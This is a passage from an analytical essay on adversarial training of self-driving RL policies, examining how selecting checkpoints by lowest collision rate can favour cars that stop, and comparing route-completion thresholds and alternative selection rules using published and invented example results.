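Once a policy has begun to stop, it may also be hard to train it to move again, because a car that halts before every event produces no data showing that it could now get past one. ChatScene's memory for ordinary driving holds 20,000 entries, or about 115 runs of normal length. If the car stopped in every run, new entries would replace all the old examples of successful driving after roughly a hundred more epochs, or sooner if the stationary runs lasted longer. The randomness in SAC's actions counteracts this by sometimes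 making the car move. This mechanism would be consistent with stopping that appears only after long training.

### A follower that drops 600 metres back

Studies of adversarial training often describe the resulting policies as too conservative. The term can cover both a cautious car, which drives slowly or keeps a large gap but still reaches its destination, and one that has learned to stop and doesn't get there. To tell them apart, researchers would need to measure how long the car stands still without cause. Three studies offer evidence about caution, but none reports that measurement.

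The most extreme caution appears in a highway experiment in *ARC* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2021), where one car follows another. The follower's policy controls only the accelerator and brake, and it first learned by imitation to stay two seconds behind the lead car. This time gap, called the headway, is the distance to the lead car divided by the follower's speed. An adversary controls the lead car and earns more reward the smaller the headway becomes. Kuutti and colleagues limited the lead car's speed and braking so that a good follower could always avoid a crash.

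The follower has no reward of its own in this set-up. It is trained to make the adversary do worse, so it gains nothing from making progress. $A$ is therefore zero in the stopping inequality, and any risk of a crash is enough to favour falling back. To counter this, Kuutti and colleagues added a distillation loss, which penalises the follower for acting differently from the original policy.

They tested each version in ordinary highway traffic and against newly trained adversaries:

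| Training | Average headway in ordinary traffic (seconds) | Collisions in ordinary traffic | Collisions against new adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 1.99 | 0 | 800 |
| Fixed adversary, no distillation | 21.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed adversary, with distillation | 3.30 | 55 | 2,490 |
| One learning adversary, with distillation | 2.02 | 0 | 1,150 |
| 25 learning adversaries, with distillation | 1.99 | 0 | 78 |

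Without distillation, the follower dropped back to an average distance of 585 metres and was the only version with no collisions in either test. It had not stopped, because a headway of 21 seconds at that distance implies a speed of roughly 28 metres per second, or 100 kilometres per hour.

The experiment was designed so that every crash was avoidable, so a policy can become extremely cautious even without unsolvable scenes. The more likely cause is that the policy got no reward for progress. The distillation loss removed most of the caution, but the policy trained with it against a fixed adversary crashed even in ordinary traffic. Only training against several learning adversaries produced a follower that kept a normal distance and crashed less often than the original. Kuutti and colleagues did not test learning adversaries without distillation, so it is unclear how much of the caution came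 from using a fixed adversary.

### Attacks that block the road

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind ChatScene, used more varied traffic in *CAT*. They rebuilt 500 recorded scenes of real traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in MetaDrive. They trained TD3 policies from scratch on 400 of the scenes and tested them on the other 100. In each training scene, one other car could become the attacker.

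The CAT paper compares four kinds of training traffic. The first is the recorded traffic, unchanged. In the second, which is rule-based, the attacker's path runs through points on the ego vehicle's planned route to leave the ego vehicle as little room as possible. The third, open-loop, uses attacks prepared before training and aimed at the ego vehicle's recorded path. The fourth, CAT, predicts 32 plausible paths for the attacker and picks the one most likely to hit the ego vehicle, based on the policy's last five runs in that scene.

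The table gives average results in per cent:

| Training traffic | Crash rate, recorded traffic | Route completion, recorded traffic | Crash rate, adversarial traffic | Route completion, adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 19.9 | 72.9 | 43.3 | 63.5 |
| Rule-based attacks | 15.6 | 62.4 | 30.3 | 56.7 |
| Open-loop attacks | 17.2 | 68.9 | 37.0 | 63.5 |
| CAT | 13.4 | 72.5 | 28.2 | 67.6 |

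A crash ends a drive early, so a policy that crashes less should normally get further. The policies trained on rule-based attacks crashed less than those trained on recorded traffic, but they covered about ten percentage points less of the route. That difference is much larger than the variation of two to four points between repeated training runs. Zhang, Li and colleagues call the policies trained on rule-based attacks over-conservative.

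The loss of progress most likely comes from over-conservative driving, but the table does not establish this. A car that left the road would also complete less of its route without adding to the crash rate. Because the scenes last only nine seconds, a car that merely drove slowly would cover less of the route too, so the results do not show that any car stopped for good.

The penalty for crashing is an unlikely cause here as well. The policy earned 1 point per metre of progress and lost 1 point for a crash and 10 for leaving the road. With 30 metres left, stopping would score better than driving on only if the chance of a crash were above 97 per cent. The larger penalty for leaving the road may have mattered more, because it makes swerving around an obstacle riskier than braking.

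Training against CAT's own attacks produced the lowest crash rates in both recorded and adversarial traffic. Route completion barely fell in recorded traffic and rose in adversarial traffic. Adversarial training therefore doesn't necessarily make a policy more cautious. Zhang, Li and colleagues credit the realism of their attacks, but CAT's attacks also adapted to the policy during training, unlike the rule-based ones, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of realism from that of adaptation.

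### Removing the unsolvable scenes

Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, tested more directly whether unsolvable scenes do harm. They argue that such scenes give the policy no useful signal and push it towards overly conservative driving. Their method, AlignADV, changes the attack generator to leave the ego vehicle a way to avoid a collision.

A rule-based expert drove each scene to test whether it was solvable. The expert is given the future path of every other vehicle. A scene counts as solvable if the expert covers at least 85 per cent of the route without a crash, so standing still does not qualify. The expert brakes for threats from the front or side and can accelerate away from threats behind, but it otherwise follows its lane. Swerving might therefore solve some of the scenes it fails.

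Mei and colleagues then trained the generator on pairs of attacks, teaching it to prefer the solvable one in each pair. The number of unsolvable attacks fell from 606 to 20, which raised the solvable share from 96.05 to 99.87 per cent. The attacks stayed about as dangerous, with an average shortest time to a collision of 0.58 seconds before and after this training.

They trained TD3 policies in MetaDrive, again on scenes from the Waymo dataset, with these results in per cent:

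| Training traffic | Crash rate, normal traffic | Route completion, normal traffic | Crash rate, adversarial traffic | Route completion, adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 18.7 | 73.7 | 40.3 | 65.8 |
| CAT's attacks | 16.0 | 75.7 | 35.8 | 67.7 |
| Solvable attacks | 14.8 | 77.8 | 33.3 | 70.1 |
| Solvable attacks, chosen for predicted weaknesses | 11.8 | 79.3 | 31.4 | 71.7 |

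Replacing CAT's attacks with solvable ones reduced the crash rate by 1.2 points in normal traffic and 2.5 points in adversarial traffic, and raised route completion by just over two points in both. All four changes are in the expected direction but about the same size as the variation between training runs. In the last row, training also used scenes more often when a model predicted that the current policy would fail them, so that row doesn't isolate the effect of solvability.

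The experiment modestly supports the idea that unsolvable scenes waste training, but it gives much less support to the claim that they make cars overcautious. Policies trained on CAT's attacks, which included the unsolvable scenes, still covered more of the route than those trained on recorded traffic alone, so AlignADV had no overall loss of progress to repair. The unsolvable share was also small. At 4 per cent, it would raise a 10 per cent chance of crashing to only about 14 per cent, far below the illustrative limit of 41 per cent. The share may have been higher among the attacks used in training, because CAT picks the most dangerous of its 32 candidates. A stronger test would vary the share of unsolvable scenes widely and record how long the car stands still.

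## How choosing the lowest collision rate favours a stopped car

A checkpoint that has learned to stop affects the published results only if somebody selects it. Selecting by collision rate alone makes that choice likely, because the rate depends only on whether each run included a crash.

### Taking the minimum

Choosing the lowest collision rate means computing

$$k_{\text{low}} = \arg\min_{k}\ c_k$$

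The formula for $c_k$, the collision rate of the checkpoint from epoch $k$, does not include distance, speed or arrival. A car that stays parked for the whole run adds no collisions to the count, just like a car that brakes for a pedestrian, steers around them and reaches its destination.

The table shows five invented checkpoints from one training run.

| Epoch | Collision rate (%) | Route completion (%) | Behaviour |
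|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 | 72 | Drives on, often brakes too late |
| 200 | 13 | 83 | Brakes earlier |
| 300 | 6 | 91 | Avoids most crashes and finishes most routes |
| 400 | 4 | 58 | Often halts and does not set off again |
| 500 | 1 | 9 | Halts soon after the start |

The collision rate is lowest at epoch 500, where the car barely leaves the start, but most people would rather ride in the car from epoch 300. The collision rate is a good guide up to epoch 300 because it falls as a result of better driving, but after that it keeps falling because the car drives less. A plot of the collision rate alone would look like steady progress until the end of training.

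A checkpoint that drives well has little chance of beating a stopped one on collision rate. If it crashes in 5 per cent of runs on average, it has about a 13 per cent chance of completing 40 test runs without a crash, and less than a 1 per cent chance of completing 100. A car that halts before every danger will usually have a collision rate of zero or close to it, however many runs there are.

Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest collision rate can also turn an occasional fault into a common one. If a training run yields ten checkpoints, and each independently has a one in ten chance of having stalled, 65 per cent of runs will contain at least one stalled checkpoint. A stalled checkpoint will usually have the lowest collision rate in its run. In practice, checkpoints from the same run resemble their neighbours, which would lower the 65 per cent figure. Even so, a fault in a small share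 of checkpoints could affect a much larger share of published results.

### Runs that never reach the danger

Stopping avoids the collision and, in many scenes, also prevents the dangerous act from happening. Zhang and colleagues print several example scripts that work this way. In one, the car ahead brakes when the ego vehicle comes close, so an ego vehicle that halts early never triggers the braking, and the other car drives away. In another, a car in the next lane merges once any vehicle is within a trigger distance of up to 30 metres. The script for a crossing pedestrian passes the ego vehicle and a distance to a ready-made crossing routine, which presumably uses them in the same way.

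Call a run exposed if the ego vehicle reaches the triggering event. Let $e$ be the share of runs that are exposed, and $h$ the collision rate among those runs. If no crashes happen in the other runs, the overall collision rate is

$$c = e \times h$$

Better braking and steering reduce $h$, while stopping early reduces $e$. Halving either one halves the collision rate, so readers cannot tell from the published rate whether the car handles danger twice as well or meets it half as often.

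This can reverse the ranking of two checkpoints, as in another invented example:

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 100 | 100 |
| Runs that reach the event | 40 | 100 |
| Collisions | 4 | 8 |
| Collision rate, all runs | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Collision rate, exposed runs | 0.10 | 0.08 |

A has the lowest overall collision rate, half of B's, so it would be selected. But A crashed in one in ten of the events it reached, compared with fewer than one in twelve for B. If A had reached the other 60 events and crashed at the same rate, it would have had 10 collisions to B's 8.

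The collision rate among exposed runs is less precise for a car that stops often, because it leaves few runs to measure. A had 4 collisions in 40 exposed runs, so its long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 23 per cent. B's could be anywhere from 4 to 15 per cent. The test therefore doesn't establish that B handles events better, but it does remove the apparent evidence that A is safer. If a car never reaches an event, its ordinary collision rate is a perfect zero, but its rate among exposed runs is zero divided by zero, which at least shows that the test has produced no information.

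ChatScene's average collision rate of 4.3 per cent fits more than one combination of $e$ and $h$. The fine-tuned policies may have reached every event and crashed in 4.3 per cent of them, or reached about a third of the events and crashed in 13.5 per cent of those, which is the best rival method's overall rate. The high overall scores make the second explanation unlikely, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how many runs reached the event, so their results do not rule it out.

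### Why exposed runs can mislead too

The policy's behaviour determines which runs reach the event, so those runs are not a random sample. Suppose 50 of 100 test scenes are easy and 50 are hard. Checkpoint C drives through all the easy scenes but halts early in most of the hard ones, while checkpoint D drives through all 100.

| | C: events reached | C: collisions | D: events reached | D: collisions |
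|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy scenes | 50 | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| 50 hard scenes | 10 | 3 | 50 | 7 |
| **All scenes** | **60** | **4** | **100** | **8** |

C and D do equally well in easy scenes, but in hard scenes C crashes 30 per cent of the time and D 14 per cent. C still has the lower collision rate among exposed runs, at 6.7 per cent against 8 per cent, because its exposed runs are mostly in easy scenes.

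The collision rate among exposed runs can also make a policy's driving look worse than it is. If a policy stopped whenever it detected danger and drove on only when it had missed something, its exposed runs would mostly be failures of perception. This is a real possibility for the policy that ChatScene fine-tuned, whose only information about other road users is a signal for a vehicle ahead.

Comparing two checkpoints only on scenes where both reach the event ensures that they are judged on the same mix of scenes. In this example, that would leave 50 easy scenes and 10 hard ones, but it would exclude the 40 hard scenes that C avoided, where its ability is most in doubt. Reporting the share of exposed runs next to the collision rate would at least show how much is missing.

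### Stops that prevent a crash

Stopping is often the right thing to do, so a test that penalised every stop would favour reckless driving. For example, *RiskStage* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on adding dangerous vehicles to recorded driving scenes, compares two versions of UniAD as another car crosses in front. UniAD is a model that plans a car's path from camera images. Both versions detect the crossing car, but the one trained without added dangers continues and crashes after 8.5 seconds, while the one trained with a half share of dangerous data gives way.

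A car that gives way has responded to a real hazard, whereas a car using the stopping strategy halts without need or fails to drive on once the road is clear. Route completion does not always separate the two. In the ChatScene scenes where a pedestrian stays in the road, a car that brakes in time and waits has passed the collision part of the test, but it may cover only about as much of the route as a car that halted for no reason a few metres earlier. Recording whether the event began would distinguish these cases.

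### Policies that hardly moved

Zhang and colleagues do not publish the collision rates of the checkpoints they rejected, so readers cannot work out how often choosing the lowest rate would have selected a checkpoint that stops the car. Three other papers report collision rates alongside measures of driving quality, but they compare separately trained systems or versions, not checkpoints from one training run. Their results can show that the two kinds of measure disagree, but not how often they disagree during fine-tuning.

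The clearest case comes from Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLM-RL*. They trained 12 policies in CARLA with the same network design but different rewards. Some of the rewards came from a model that compares images with text, and scored how closely the scene matched a description such as a clear road with no accidents. They then tested each policy on ten routes in ordinary traffic, repeating the training three times. These are the eight policies with the fewest collisions:

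| Policy | Collisions per run | Average speed (km/h) | Distance per run (m) | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-RM | 0.00 | 0.08 | 3.6 | 0 |
| RoboCLIP | 0.03 | 0.13 | 3.5 | 0 |
| TIRL-SAC | 0.07 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 0 |
| VLM-SR | 0.07 | 0.06 | 2.3 | 0 |
| LORD | 0.07 | 0.36 | 4.1 | 0 |
| VLM-RL | 0.10 | 14.4 | 138 | 40 |
| DriveVLM-RL | 0.20 | 14.5 | 187 | 57 |
| Chen-SAC | 0.50 | 24.3 | 162 | 50 |

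The five policies with the fewest collisions never reached a destination. VLM-RM had no collisions, but it drove only about 108 metres in total across its 30 test runs, less than DriveVLM-RL covered in an average run. A run in this experiment ends when the car stays below 1 km/h for more than 90 seconds, and it counts as collision-free if nothing has hit the car by then.

A car that stays near its starting point meets fewer hazards even in ordinary traffic, where there is no scripted event to avoid. Huang and colleagues also tested the same DriveVLM-RL policies in different amounts of traffic. The policies averaged no collisions per run on empty roads, 0.20 with normal traffic and 0.30 with twice as many vehicles. Since their skill was the same in all three tests, the differences show how much the collision rate depends on what a car encounters.

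A nearly stationary car does not always avoid collisions entirely. In the table, TIRL-SAC, VLM-SR and LORD each averaged 0.07 collisions per run, or about two in 30 runs. The paper does not report who hit whom. In one of ChatScene's right-turn scenarios, a car ahead suddenly reverses and could hit an ego vehicle stopped behind it. In simulators where other cars follow recorded paths without reacting, a stopped car may also be hit from behind. Such collisions make choosing the lowest collision rate slightly less likely to pick a stopped car. They would not have changed the outcome in this comparison, because all five policies that hardly moved still had fewer collisions than any policy that completed a route.

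Collisions per kilometre give almost the opposite ranking. During training, an episode could last until the car had driven 3,000 metres, so a policy that kept going had many more chances to crash. The five policies with the lowest collision rates per episode had the five highest rates per kilometre, between 35 and 131. The policy Revolve-auto crashed in 93 per cent of its episodes, more than any other policy, but had the fewest collisions per kilometre, at 0.81. Neither figure is a fair measure of skill by itself. If a car covers only a few metres, one collision gives it a very high rate per kilometre.

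Even among policies that did drive, fewer collisions did not mean better driving. VLM-RL crashed half as often as DriveVLM-RL in the test, but it completed fewer routes, and its average speed at impact was 10.1 km/h, compared with 1.8 km/h for DriveVLM-RL. A collision rate leaves out how bad the crashes were, which impact speed helps to show. The differences in both collisions and impact speed are uncertain, because results varied widely between the three repeats.

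### Slower cars with fewer crashes

In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training produced a milder disagreement. Their traffic generator, SAGE, has an adjustable level of aggression, which they raised gradually during training. They compared SAGE with three kinds of training traffic from the CAT experiment: recorded traffic, rule-based attacks and CAT's own attacks. They trained all the policies in MetaDrive on 300 scenes from the Waymo dataset and tested them on 70 others.

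Collision rates and route completion are in per cent, and speeds are presumably in metres per second. The adversarial test used SAGE's attacks.

| Training traffic | Collision rate, recorded traffic | Route completion, recorded traffic | Average speed, recorded traffic | Collision rate, adversarial traffic | Route completion, adversarial traffic | Average speed, adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
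| Recorded | 23 | 72 | 9.0 | 44 | 62 | 8.8 |
| Rule-based attacks | 13 | 63 | 6.0 | 33 | 50 | 6.0 |
| CAT | 18 | 67 | 7.2 | 37 | 58 | 6.9 |
| SAGE | 16 | 77 | 9.3 | 31 | 69 | 9.0 |

In recorded traffic, someone choosing the policy with the lowest collision rate would pick the one trained on rule-based attacks, which was the slowest of the four and covered the least of the route. Its collision rate was only three percentage points lower than the SAGE-trained policy's, well within the variation between training runs, while its route completion was 14 points lower. In adversarial traffic, the SAGE-trained policy had both the fewest collisions and the highest route completion, so it would be chosen on either measure. Of the other two adversarially trained policies, the one trained on rule-based attacks crashed slightly less often than the CAT-trained one, but it was slower and covered eight percentage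 points less of the route.

In the earlier experiment by CAT's developers, rule-based training also led to low route completion, but the CAT-trained policy, rather than the rule-based one, had the fewest crashes.

As in the CAT experiment, slow driving and leaving the road could both lower route completion. The speeds in the table show that slow driving contributed. Nie and colleagues also count crashes and departures from the road in a single total, which was highest for the policy trained on rule-based attacks in both kinds of traffic, although the differences are small. A car that leaves the road before the attacker arrives avoids the attack just as a stopped car does, so a low collision rate can hide that failure too.

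### Fewer collisions in plans, worse driving

In *RiskStage*, the lowest collision rate did not coincide with the best driving, for a different reason. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned three camera-based models (UniAD, VAD and DiffusionDrive) on data that was 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent adversarial. These models learn from example paths instead of rewards.

The researchers tested the models in two ways. In the open-loop test, a model plans the next three seconds from a recorded position, and the researchers check whether the planned path hits anyone, but the car never follows the plan. In the closed-loop test, the model drives in a simulator, so its earlier decisions affect the situations it faces later. The closed-loop score is the share of the route covered multiplied by a measure that combines collisions, staying on the road, safety margins and comfort.

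The table compares the models trained without adversarial data, with the mixture that gave the best closed-loop score, and with adversarial data only:

| Model | Adversarial data (%) | Open-loop collision rate (%) | Closed-loop score | Closed-loop route completion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0 | 19.3 | 0.331 | 46 |
| UniAD | 25 | 17.6 | 0.413 | 58 |
| UniAD | 100 | 16.9 | 0.304 | 54 |
| VAD | 0 | 21.4 | 0.185 | 44 |
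| VAD | 50 | 20.0 | 0.245 | 46 |
| VAD | 100 | 19.5 | 0.214 | 44 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0 | 19.1 | 0.297 | 38 |
| DiffusionDrive | 50 | 17.8 | 0.348 | 42 |
| DiffusionDrive | 100 | 16.7 | 0.295 | 39 |

For all three models, choosing the version with the lowest open-loop collision rate would have meant choosing the one trained only on adversarial data, even though a version trained on a mixture with 25 or 50 per cent adversarial data had the best closed-loop score.

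Stopping doesn't explain this result, because the versions trained only on adversarial data covered slightly more of the route than those trained on none, and did worse on the closed-loop collision check. The two tests also used different scenes, with added dangers in the open-loop test and ten ordinary recorded scenarios in the closed-loop one. With so few scenarios and a single training run per mixture, the exact best proportion of adversarial data could easily change in a repeat. Still, the pattern across three models is a reason to doubt that the version with the fewest collisions in dangerous scenes will be the best driver elsewhere.

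## What a minimum route completion does and does not exclude

ChatScene's rule uses route completion only as an entry condition. With $c_k$ for the collision rate of checkpoint $k$, $\bar p_k$ for its average route completion and $\tau$ (tau) for the completion threshold, the general rule is

$$k^*(\tau) = \arg\min_{k}\ c_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar p_k > \tau$$

Zhang and colleagues set the minimum route completion $\tau$ to 0.3. Raising $\tau$ can only remove candidates, so the selected checkpoint's collision rate either stays the same or gets worse. The threshold affects the result only if the checkpoint with the lowest collision rate has a route completion below $\tau$.

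### What the position of the event guarantees

Tying the threshold to the place where the dangerous events typically begin makes sense for a single run, but the rule applies to an average over runs. Let $q$ be the position of the event as a share of the route, and $e$ the share of runs that reach it. A run that reaches the event covers at most the whole route, and a run that doesn't covers at most $q$. Therefore

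$$\bar p \le e + (1-e)\,q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e \ge \frac{\bar p - q}{1-q}$$

With $q = 0.3$ and an average just above 0.3, the lower limit on $e$ is barely above zero, so the threshold guarantees only that at least one run got past the 30 per cent mark. An average of 0.65 would be needed to guarantee that half the runs reached the event, and 0.93 to guarantee nine in ten. These are worst cases, and most cars with an average of 0.65 would reach the event in more than half their runs.

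The threshold excludes a car that never sets off or halts in the first 30 per cent of every route. The five policies in the DriveVLM-RL comparison that covered about four metres or less per run would almost certainly have failed it.

### Three cars that the threshold can misjudge

Suppose a car drives normally until a pedestrian steps out 45 per cent of the way along the route. It brakes in time but never moves again, even after the pedestrian has gone. If it does this in every run, it has no collisions and an average completion of 45 per cent, so it passes a 30 per cent minimum. If the events come after the 30 per cent mark, any car that reaches them will pass. The collision rate is evidence that this car can brake, but the car would strand its passengers at the first hazard.

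A car can also meet the minimum route completion without triggering the event. Suppose a route is 150 metres long, and a pedestrian at the halfway point starts to cross when the car comes within 15 metres. A car that always stops after 55 metres is still 20 metres away, so the pedestrian stays on the pavement. The car has completed 37 per cent of the route with no collisions.

The second car finishes 40 per cent of its routes and never moves on the rest. It also meets the minimum, because its average completion is 0.4, the same as for a car that covers 40 per cent of every route. Averaging over runs is the usual practice. Xu and colleagues define completion that way for SafeBench, and *FREA* (2024), a paper on generating dangerous but reasonable traffic, reports the average share of the route left uncovered. SafeBench's measure of driving time wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it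 includes only completed routes, so the second car can still have an excellent average time.

Average route completion can also be high when a car stalls on one kind of scene. ChatScene's own scenes make up about a fifth of the test set, so a car that never moved on them and finished all the others would have an average completion of about 80 per cent.

The third car stops for good reason but may still fall below the minimum. When a pedestrian appears on a straight road, Xu and colleagues describe the car's task as an emergency brake or an avoidance manoeuvre, so braking is acceptable. If the pedestrian stops 28 per cent of the way along the route and the car waits until time runs out, its completion is 28 per cent. A checkpoint that did this in every scene would be ineligible. Such failures should be rare with a threshold of 0.3, provided the events do come later in the route. At 0.5, the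 waiting car would fail whenever the event came in the first half.

### Comparing 0.3 with the policies before fine-tuning

Before fine-tuning, SafeBench's three pretrained policies covered an average of 54.4 per cent of the route on ChatScene's scenes and crashed in 83.1 per cent of runs. A fine-tuned policy could therefore meet a minimum route completion of 0.3 while covering little more than half as much of the route as these policies did.

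Crashes explain much of the low completion, because they cut runs short. Let $x$ be the average completion in runs with a crash and $y$ the average in runs without one. Then

$$\bar p = c\,x + (1-c)\,y$$

If every crash-free run finished the route, $y$ is 1 and $x$ is (0.544 − 0.169) / 0.831, or about 0.45. If some crash-free runs fell short, $x$ must be higher. On average, then, crashes happened at least 45 per cent of the way along the route, which fits the claim that they typically come after 30 per cent. On the scenes of Ruan and colleagues, the three policies crashed in 89.3 per cent of runs and completed 57.0 per cent of the route, so the same calculation gives at least 52 per cent.

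On the scenes SafeBench selected, the calculation gives a crash position of 58 per cent for SAC and TD3 and 59 per cent for PPO. Because these positions are so close, differences in collision rate could explain nearly all of the differences in completion. Completion therefore adds little to the collision rate for these policies.

After fine-tuning, crashes are too rare to explain low completion. A policy that crashes in 4.3 per cent of runs, ChatScene's average, can lose at most 4.3 percentage points of completion to crashes. If its completion were 31 per cent, at least 64 of the 69 missing points would have to come from crash-free runs in which the car stopped, ran out of time or failed in some other way. Reporting $y$, the average completion in crash-free runs, would separate these failures from crashes.

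The 54.4 per cent figure is not a proper baseline for the fine-tuned checkpoints, however, because it averages three policies over all ten routes. The checkpoints all came from SAC and were tested only on the pooled scenes on the two test routes, where the original SAC policy crashed in 55.9 per cent of runs. Zhang and colleagues do not publish that policy's route completion there, but it would have been between 69 and 78 per cent if the crashes came 45 to 60 per cent of the way along and all other runs finished. If this estimate is roughly right, a checkpoint could lose more than half of the original policy's completion and still be eligible.

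### Other ways to set the requirement

The simulator can record whether the pedestrian started to cross or the car ahead started to brake, so researchers could require that event to begin in, say, 90 per cent of the test runs. Unlike a single minimum route completion of 0.3 for all eight scenario types, this directly sets a minimum share of runs that expose the policy to the event, and it works whether the event comes early or late.

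A checkpoint might have to keep at least 90 per cent of the policy's route completion before fine-tuning. This is a weak requirement on adversarial scenes, because the original policy crashes so often that its completion is only 54.4 per cent. A checkpoint would then need to reach only 49 per cent. The comparison works better with a measure that crashes barely affect, such as completion in crash-free runs. The data-flywheel paper similarly set its limit on unnecessary braking relative to the model before training.

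Researchers could also test route completion separately in ordinary traffic. SafeBench has a harmless version of each scenario type, identical except that an autopilot drives the other vehicles. The SAC policy's overall score was 0.833 in these versions and 0.497 in the dangerous ones. Crashes would lower completion less often in the harmless versions, so researchers could set the minimum at 0.9 or higher. A car that stops for no reason would fail this test, but one that stops permanently only after a real hazard would still pass.

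A selection rule could require the car to reach its destination in at least 80 per cent of runs. Half-finished routes then could not make up for missing arrivals, as they can when route completion is averaged. Bench2Drive, a benchmark for driving models, also judges each route separately. According to *SafeDrive* (2026), it counts a route as a success only if the car reaches its destination within the time limit and commits no infractions. The disadvantage of requiring arrivals is that every crash also counts as a failure to arrive, so a hard scenario type may have no eligible checkpoint. In ScenePilot's experiment, the policy fine-tuned on ChatScene's lane-change scenes crashed in 55 per cent of its test runs, so it could have arrived in at most 45 per cent.

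The table applies some of these requirements to the three cars described above, assuming the parked car gets close enough to set off the event.

| Requirement | Drives to the hazard, then parks for good | Finishes 40% of routes, never moves on the rest | Waits for a pedestrian who never leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average completion above 0.3 | Passes | Passes | Fails if the event comes early |
| Event begins in 90% of runs | Passes | Fails | Passes |
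| 90% completion in ordinary traffic | Passes | Fails if it also stalls there | Passes |
| Arrives in 80% of runs | Fails | Fails | Fails |

None of these requirements reliably accepts the waiting car while rejecting the parked one. The two cars behave identically in a scene where the pedestrian never leaves, but if the pedestrian walked on after five seconds, only the waiting car would set off again. Researchers could therefore require arrival only in scenes where the road clears or the car has room to steer around the obstacle. In the other scenes, they could require only that the event begins.

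### How the threshold changes the selected checkpoint

The table shows five invented checkpoints from one fine-tuning run. The last column gives the route completion each would have if every crash-free drive finished the route and every crash came halfway along it.

| Epoch | Collision rate (%) | Route completion (%) | Completion if only crashes cut runs short (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 16 | 92 | 92 |
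| 200 | 8 | 96 | 96 |
| 300 | 6 | 71 | 97 |
| 400 | 4 | 44 | 98 |
| 500 | 0 | 11 | 100 |

Without a threshold, the lowest collision rate selects epoch 500. The other choices are:

| Completion threshold | Selected epoch | Collision rate (%) | Route completion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 400 | 4 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 6 | 71 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 8 | 96 |

A minimum route completion of 0.3 selects the policy from epoch 400, which has 4 crashes in 100 test runs and 44 per cent completion. Raising the minimum to 0.8 selects the policy from epoch 200, which has 8 crashes and 96 per cent completion. With 100 runs, the difference in crashes could easily be chance, but the difference in completion could not. Crashes explain the whole shortfall in completion at epoch 200, but only 2 of the 56 points at epoch 400.

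A threshold of 0.8 suits this run but not every scenario type. If crashes happen 45 per cent of the way along the route, a policy that crashes in more than about 36 per cent of runs cannot reach 80 per cent completion, even if it never stops unnecessarily. The lane-change policy that crashed in 55 per cent of runs would reach about 70 per cent at best. Researchers who use a high threshold need to decide beforehand what to report if no checkpoint meets it.

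### Choosing the threshold after seeing the results

Suppose a rival method's selected checkpoint has a collision rate of 5 per cent and a completion of 95 per cent at all three thresholds. At 0.3, the method in the table has the lower collision rate, at 4 per cent. At 0.5 and 0.8, it has the higher one, at 6 and 8 per cent. Someone who has seen these figures can decide which method wins by choosing the threshold, and all three values sound reasonable. Even an honest researcher may find the more favourable value easier to justify.

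Zhang and colleagues introduced their rule after noticing that policies were stopping, so they had seen at least some results. But they justify the 0.3 threshold by where the events occur, which doesn't depend on which method wins. Ruan and colleagues took the same value from earlier work, which left them less room to adjust it in favour of their method, although a threshold fixed in advance can still be too low.

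The simplest protection is to write down the threshold and the reason for it before evaluating any checkpoint. Publishing every checkpoint's collision rate and route completion would help more, because readers could then apply their own threshold. ChatScene has so few checkpoints per run that the full list would fit in an appendix.

### Two-step selection in Gran Turismo

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) describe a selection procedure that applies behavioural thresholds before a full evaluation. They trained policies to drive fast, aggressively or timidly in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, using rewards learned from people's preferences between recorded drives and from lap times.

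A training run lasted about 2,200 epochs. Every five epochs, the researchers saved the policy and tested it on a small subset of the game's 552 cars, since testing all of them that often would have cost too much. They then removed the policies that did not meet "predefined thresholds" for the intended style:

- For fast driving, the lap time had to be less than 0.979 times that of the game's built-in driver in the same car.
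- For aggressive driving, they dropped the slowest 25 per cent, judged by finishing place and best lap time, and any policy with fewer than seven overtaking attempts.
- For timid driving, they kept the 15 per cent with the fewest overtaking attempts.

They tested the remaining policies on all 552 cars and reported the best one for each style.

The speed requirement for aggressive driving works like a minimum route completion, because it removes policies that bump into other cars without racing well. The timid style had no such minimum. With one of the learned rewards, the selected timid policies averaged 1.0 collisions per race, compared with 4.4 under the default reward, and finished about 19th out of 20 after starting last. The researchers wanted a car that hangs back, but the timid filter would be a poor way to find a safe driver.

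The thresholds may have depended partly on the results. Muslimani and colleagues write that using separate criteria for the two styles produced more aggressive and more timid policies than using opposite extremes of the same measures. This suggests that they tried more than one set of criteria. They do not explain how they chose 0.979 or seven attempts.

The fast-driving results also show a weakness of filtering on a small sample. The researchers applied the same selection to the policies trained with the two comparison rewards, yet on all 552 cars those policies averaged 0.991 and 0.996 times the built-in driver's lap time, both above the limit of 0.979. The paper does not say whether the policies did better on the subset than on the full set or the researchers relaxed the limit when no policy met it.

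Route completion has the same problem near the threshold. A car that finishes a quarter of its routes in the long run and never moves on the rest should fail a minimum of 0.3, but on 40 test scenes it has about an 18 per cent chance of passing by finishing more than 12. Checking the requirement again on a larger set of scenes would catch most such cases.

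## Which stage of training to search, and on which scenes

Researchers can select only from the checkpoints they test, and the collision rates they measure depend on the test scenes. The choice of checkpoints and scenes affects how likely researchers are to select a policy that avoids collisions by stopping, and how far readers can trust the published collision rate.

### The checkpoint window

ChatScene searches the checkpoints at 50-epoch intervals after epoch 100. Its rule sets no upper bound, so the search continues until training ends at epoch 500.

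Starting the search late excludes policies that have barely adapted. By epoch 100, each of the 80 training scenes has come up only a little more than once. The late start mainly saves testing. It probably changes few results, because a policy that still drives much as it did before fine-tuning will crash often and rarely have the lowest collision rate.

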